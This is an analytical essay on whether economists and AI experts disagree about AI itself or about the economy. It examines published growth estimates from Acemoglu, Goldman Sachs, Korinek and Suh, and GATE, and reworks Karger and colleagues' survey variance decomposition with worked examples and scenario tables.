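Comparing the forecasts with actual growth will take much longer. Nobody can score even Karger and colleagues' questions about 2026 until the year is over, and average growth for 2025–2030 may be little help in judging which profession forecast better. Suppose an economist forecasts 2.5%, a computer scientist forecasts 3.0%, and each puts 80% of the probability within 1.5 points of that figure. If growth is exactly 3.0%, the computer scientist will have given that result only about 10% more probability than the economist did. The two professions' forecasts under rapid progress differ more, so actual growth would make it easier to judge between them, but only if rapid progress happens.

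## Whether the remaining disagreement is about AI or about the economy

A modest gap remains when economists and AI experts answer the same question. The median AI expert in Karger and colleagues' survey expects economic growth of 3.0% a year in 2045–2050, half a percentage point more than the median economist. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, the gap widens to 1.8 points. The two groups may disagree about how AI will develop, or about how the same AI would affect the economy. Two attempts to determine which explanation is right have reached opposite conclusions.

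### Published forecasts that start from different AI

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham lists 14 published estimates of how much AI could add to annual growth, and the assumptions behind each. Twelve are below three percentage points. The other two are 18% and 30%.

Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and less about its present economic impact, how fast it will spread, and how well its services can replace those of humans.

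The estimates at the two ends of his list assume very different AI. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is the lowest. The investment bank Goldman Sachs published one in the middle in 2023. The two highest come from a paper by Anton Korinek and his co-author Suh, and from GATE, a model built at Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Effect on annual growth | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Adds 0.07 points | Takes over 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
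| Goldman Sachs | Adds 1.5 points | Handles tasks up to level 4 on a seven-level difficulty scale, without robots |
| Korinek and Suh | Growth reaches 18% | Takes over every task within 20 years |
| GATE | Growth reaches 30% | Takes over most tasks within two decades |

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* calls Korinek's figure 25 times Acemoglu's, but this divides one year's growth (18%) by a productivity gain spread over ten years (0.71%). Using annual rates for both, the ratio is about 250. Even this ratio compares different quantities, because Acemoglu estimated total factor productivity and Korinek and Suh estimated output.

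Some of the evidence in the list supports Cunningham. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of US tasks, that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that they would save 27% of the labor cost each time. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the research into the same formula and got a median of 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. The economic reasoning was the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from the inputs. (One of the inputs is the share of tasks that firms automate profitably, which depends on adoption as well as on AI.)

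Acemoglu's formula can also show what would happen if he and Korinek agreed about AI. If automating 4.6% of tasks raises productivity by 0.71%, automating all of them at the same saving would raise it by about 15%. Over ten years that is 1.4 points a year, still far below what Korinek and Suh found. Some of the remaining gap is also about AI, since better AI would save more than 27% per task. But much of it comes from their economic model, in which machines can replace scarce workers and the economy can keep building more machines. GATE differs from Acemoglu's formula in a similar way. It can produce growth of 12% a year when AI does only 40% of tasks, while Acemoglu's formula would add about 0.6 points a year. His method is meant for small changes, so these figures aren't what he would forecast for such advanced AI, but they do show that different assumptions about AI can't explain the whole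 range of forecasts.

Several of these figures come from scenarios, and a researcher can model a scenario without expecting it to happen. Korinek and Suh also modeled a business-as-usual case and one in which full automation takes five years. According to Cunningham, GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he doesn't personally predict 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years. Two economists with identical expectations about AI could have published the 0.07 and the 18%, if one had chosen to study the next decade and the other full automation.

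People who assume the same AI capabilities can still disagree about economic growth. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, two people debate what happens once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks. One gave explosive growth a 65% chance, while the other gave it 10% to 20%, with most of that probability near the low end of what would count as explosive. These are only two people's views, so finding out how common such disagreement is would take a survey.

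### How the variance decomposition works

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim on their own respondents with a variance decomposition. Like the calculation for the LEAP panel, it separates people's own uncertainty from the disagreement between them, but it also splits each of these into a part about growth within a scenario and a part about which scenario will happen. To illustrate it, they invented two forecasters of growth in 2030:

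| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth with rapid progress | Growth without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0%, give or take 0.9 | 2.0%, give or take 0.6 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0%, give or take 0.9 | 2.4%, give or take 0.6 |

The "give or take" figures are standard deviations. A standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in percentage points.

The method pools the two forecasts by picking A or B at random, drawing a scenario using that person's odds, and then drawing a growth rate from that person's forecast for the scenario. Rapid progress comes up 25% of the time, and in four-fifths of those cases the person picked was A, who thinks it more likely. Pooled growth with rapid progress therefore averages 0.8 × 8.0% + 0.2 × 6.0% = 7.6%. Without rapid progress it averages 2.24%.

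If *Y* is growth, *R* is the scenario and *I* is the forecaster, the total variance is

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*)] + Var(E[E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*])

where E means "the average of" and the vertical bar means "given". The table lists the four terms in the same order, with their values in the example.

| What the term measures | Variance | Share |
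|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 0.47 | 8% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.19 | 3% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.74 | 78% |
| Disagreement about the odds of the scenarios | 0.65 | 11% |

Only the two disagreement terms bear on Cunningham's claim. To measure disagreement about growth, the method compares A's and B's averages within each scenario (8.0% and 6.0% with rapid progress, 2.0% and 2.4% without it) and weights the results by how often each scenario comes up. To measure disagreement about the odds, it assigns both people the pooled growth rates of 7.6% and 2.24% and lets only their probabilities differ. A then expects growth of 4.4% and B expects 2.8%, which gives a variance of 0.65.

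This pair disagrees more than three times as much about the odds as about growth, so Cunningham would be right about them. The method can therefore produce his answer.

Respondents didn't supply complete distributions, so Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth, once for the unconditional forecast and once for the rapid scenario. They didn't have these percentiles for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they combined the two and calculated a single forecast for them from the unconditional and rapid forecasts. For example, someone who expects 2.5% growth overall and 3.3% with rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 14% chance, must expect an average of (2.5% − 0.14 × 3.3%) / 0.86, or about 2.4%, across the other two scenarios.

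### Economists disagree far more about growth than about the odds

The total standard deviation of economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–2030 was 1.49 percentage points. The table shows the share of the variance that comes from each of four sources, both for economists alone and for economists and AI experts pooled. The figures in brackets convert each share into percentage points. They don't sum to the total because standard deviations, unlike variances, can't be added.

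| Source of the spread | Economists, 2030 | Pooled, 2030 | Pooled, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% (1.33) | 79.1% (1.33) | 69.1% (1.86) |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% (0.60) | 15.5% (0.59) | 26.3% (1.15) |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% (0.33) | 5.1% (0.34) | 4.2% (0.46) |
| Disagreement about the odds | 0.3% (0.08) | 0.4% (0.09) | 0.3% (0.12) |

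Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty, and would remain even if they all agreed with each other. Where they disagree, they differ far more about growth than about the odds. Differences about growth account for 16.1% of the variance and differences about the odds for 0.3%, a ratio of more than 50 to 1. Variance exaggerates the contrast, but in percentage points the figures are 0.60 and 0.08, so the differences about growth are still about seven times as large.

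The pattern is even clearer for labor force participation in 2050. Among economists and AI experts together, disagreement about participation within a scenario makes up 51.5% of the variance, and disagreement about how likely each scenario is makes up 0.4%. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and much less about how fast AI will improve. The written explanations fit this conclusion, because economists mostly based their forecasts on past growth, slow adoption, demographics and politics.

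Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median chance had only slightly higher unconditional growth forecasts than the rest, and slightly lower participation forecasts. The two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

### What the method could have found

This overlap was almost inevitable. The published figures imply that economists expected rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth in 2025–2030, so assuming different odds of rapid progress barely changes a growth forecast, as was also true for the LEAP panel's economists.

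The small effect also limits what the variance decomposition can show. The economists would disagree most about the odds if half were certain of rapid progress and half were certain it wouldn't happen. With an effect of one point, their forecasts would then have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, still less than the 0.6 points that came from disagreement about growth. So the method would have found the economic disagreement to be larger whatever these economists had believed about AI's progress.

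This partly supports Karger and colleagues, because the belief that superhuman AI would add only a percentage point to growth is itself a belief about the economy. But most of the economists share that belief. If they had expected rapid progress to add 20 points, their actual differences over how likely such progress is would have produced about 1.6 points of disagreement, and Cunningham's answer would have been more plausible. His answer may therefore hold among people who expect explosive growth, and Karger and colleagues admit that their survey may not have fully captured that view.

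The method also reduces the weight of large booms by counting growth above 10% a year as 10% in the pooled distributions, to stop outliers from dominating the variance. In a simple calculation with normal growth of 2.5%, a 14% chance of 30% growth would produce 13 times as much between-scenario variance as the same chance of 10% growth. With the cap, both produce the same variance.

The other choice was to drop respondents whose forecasts were inconsistent. For example, someone might expect overall growth of 3%, give or take 1 point, but also see a 30% chance of rapid progress with growth of 6%. The difference between the scenarios alone would produce a standard deviation of nearly 2 points, so the overall forecast is too narrow. For growth in 2025–2030, this rule removed 7% of the economists' forecasts and 22% of the AI experts'. It removes people who combine high odds of rapid progress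 with a large effect on growth, whose forecasts depend most on those odds.

These choices seem to have affected the results. The AI experts' median forecasts for 2045–2050 suggest that rapid progress would add about 1.9 points to growth compared with the other two scenarios, but the components of their variance imply only about 1.2.

#### Disagreement about ordinary growth

"Disagreement about growth within a scenario" also covers more than the effects of very capable AI. Of the 16.1% for economists, 10.5 percentage points come from the combined slow and moderate scenario and 5.6 from the rapid one. So nearly two-thirds of this disagreement is about growth in a world without rapid AI progress, where people may differ about immigration, trade or population aging.

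Economists disagree more about growth when they assume very capable AI. Their average forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points in the rapid-progress scenario, compared with 0.5 points in the other two scenarios combined. But they give the rapid scenario little weight because they think it unlikely, so their present forecasts differ mostly for other reasons. Karger and colleagues' summary obscures this by attributing the disagreement to the effects of highly capable AI.

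Combining the slow and moderate scenarios creates a bias in the other direction. Economists disagreed more about the chance of slow progress than about anything else to do with AI, with the middle half giving answers from 17% to 60%. The method counts this as disagreement about AI only if it affects the chance of rapid progress. However, it has little effect on growth, because the economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–2030 are 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. If the spread in their odds is roughly bell-shaped, its standard deviation is about 32 percentage points, which translates to 0.19 points of growth (0.32 × 0.6). Counting that as disagreement about AI would raise AI's share to about 2%, still well below the share from disagreement about growth.

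### Splitting the gap between economists and AI experts

All of these figures describe differences between individuals, who can disagree widely even if the average economist and the average AI expert agree. For growth in 2045–2050, the pooled variance is only about 2% larger than the average of the two groups' own variances. Knowing which group someone belongs to therefore barely helps predict their forecast, and a calculation that explains the variation within the groups, about 98% of the total, needn't explain the gap between them.

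The scenario forecasts allow a more direct estimate. The table uses each group's average odds and its median growth forecasts for 2045–2050. The last column multiplies the difference in growth by the economists' odds.

| Scenario | Economists' odds | AI experts' odds | Economists' growth | AI experts' growth | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 38.1% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 0.23 points |
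| Moderate | 47.4% | 45.9% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 0.57 points |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 16.1% | 3.5% | 5.3% | 0.25 points |

These contributions add up to 1.05 points. The groups also assign slightly different odds to the scenarios, which adds another 0.04, for a total of 1.09. On this estimate, the difference in odds accounts for about 4% of the gap, and nearly all the rest comes from different growth forecasts for the same scenario.

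The total is only an approximation, since it is twice the actual gap of 0.5 points between the two unconditional medians. Medians don't combine as averages do. Weighting the AI experts' scenario medians by their odds gives 3.7%, but their median unconditional forecast is 3.0%. This is partly because a person's median takes little account of an unlikely boom, and partly because different people are in the middle of the group for each scenario. The shares are therefore rough too, but more informative than the total.

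In the full calculation, the rapid scenario accounts for about a quarter of the published gap, although its 0.25 points would seem to explain half if considered alone. More than half of the gap comes from the moderate scenario, because both groups think moderate progress is much more likely than rapid progress. So the AI experts don't have to believe in superhuman AI by 2030 to forecast more growth than economists do.

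AI experts put the chance of rapid progress at 16%. If they had shared the economists' growth forecasts within each scenario, they would have needed to put it at about 60% for their overall growth forecast to be half a point higher than the economists'.

Sampling error makes the size of each contribution uncertain, but it doesn't undermine the conclusion about the odds. Under rapid progress, the 95% confidence interval for the median forecast is 3.5% to 7.0% for AI experts and 3.0% to 4.0% for economists, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 1.8 points. The intervals don't overlap in the slow scenario (2.5% to 3.0% for AI experts, 2.0% to 2.1% for economists) and share only an endpoint in the moderate one.

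The forecasts of the LEAP panel's computer scientists allow a similar estimate for AI researchers. Their median growth forecasts for 2045–2050 were 2.7% under slow AI progress, 3.4% under moderate and 5.5% under rapid, compared with 2.5%, 3.4% and 4.0% for the panel's economists. Only the median odds of each scenario are available, so they have to be rescaled to add up to 100%. The computer scientists' higher growth forecasts under slow and rapid progress then put their overall forecast about 0.4 points above the economists', but their lower odds of rapid progress up to 2030 narrow that gap by about 0.1 points.

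### Beliefs about AI after 2030

Both calculations count a difference within a scenario as a difference about the economy. This is reasonable for the forecasts that end in 2030 but doubtful for those for 2045–2050, because the scenarios stop at the end of 2030. If AI experts assumed that AI would keep improving after that and economists assumed a plateau, they would be disagreeing about AI, but both calculations would count the disagreement as economic.

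Karger and colleagues accept that their case against Cunningham would be weaker if respondents had pictured different AI within the same scenario. They think this effect was small, but even respondents who pictured the same AI in 2030 could have very different expectations for 2045.

Something of this kind seems to have affected the AI experts' answers. Disagreement within a scenario accounts for 14% of the variance in their growth forecasts for 2030 and 31% for 2050. For participation, it rises from 16% to 62%. Economic disagreements could also build up over twenty years, so the increase alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

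The gap between the groups also grows over time. In 2025–2030, the AI experts' median is 0.3 points higher than the economists' under slow progress and 0.4 points higher under both moderate and rapid progress. By 2045–2050, it is 0.6 points higher under slow progress, 1.2 under moderate and 1.8 under rapid. If economists only expected businesses to take longer to adopt the AI of 2030, much of the delayed growth should arrive by the late 2040s, and the gap should shrink. The growing gap suggests that the groups expect different AI after 2030, or that they disagree about how much growth AI can produce once it is widely used.

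The productivity forecasts suggest that the remaining disagreement is about the economy. Under rapid progress, both groups' median forecast for TFP growth in 2045–2050 is 2.5% a year. Under moderate progress, the medians are 1.9% for AI experts and 1.8% for economists. If AI experts expected much better technology in the 2040s than economists do, they should also expect faster TFP growth. If capital earns a third of income and the workforce is constant, TFP growth of 2.5% leads to output growth of about 3.75% in the long run. This is close to the economists' forecast of 3.5%, but the AI experts' 5.3% requires a further contribution from capital or labor, such as a rapid build-up of machines that do people's work.

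The AI experts may have had that in mind, in which case the disagreement is about how the economy uses the technology. They may also have been unfamiliar with TFP and stayed close to the historical figures shown on the screen. The 95% confidence interval for their median TFP forecast under rapid progress runs from 2.0% to 4.5%, so it is still possible that the two groups expect different technology.
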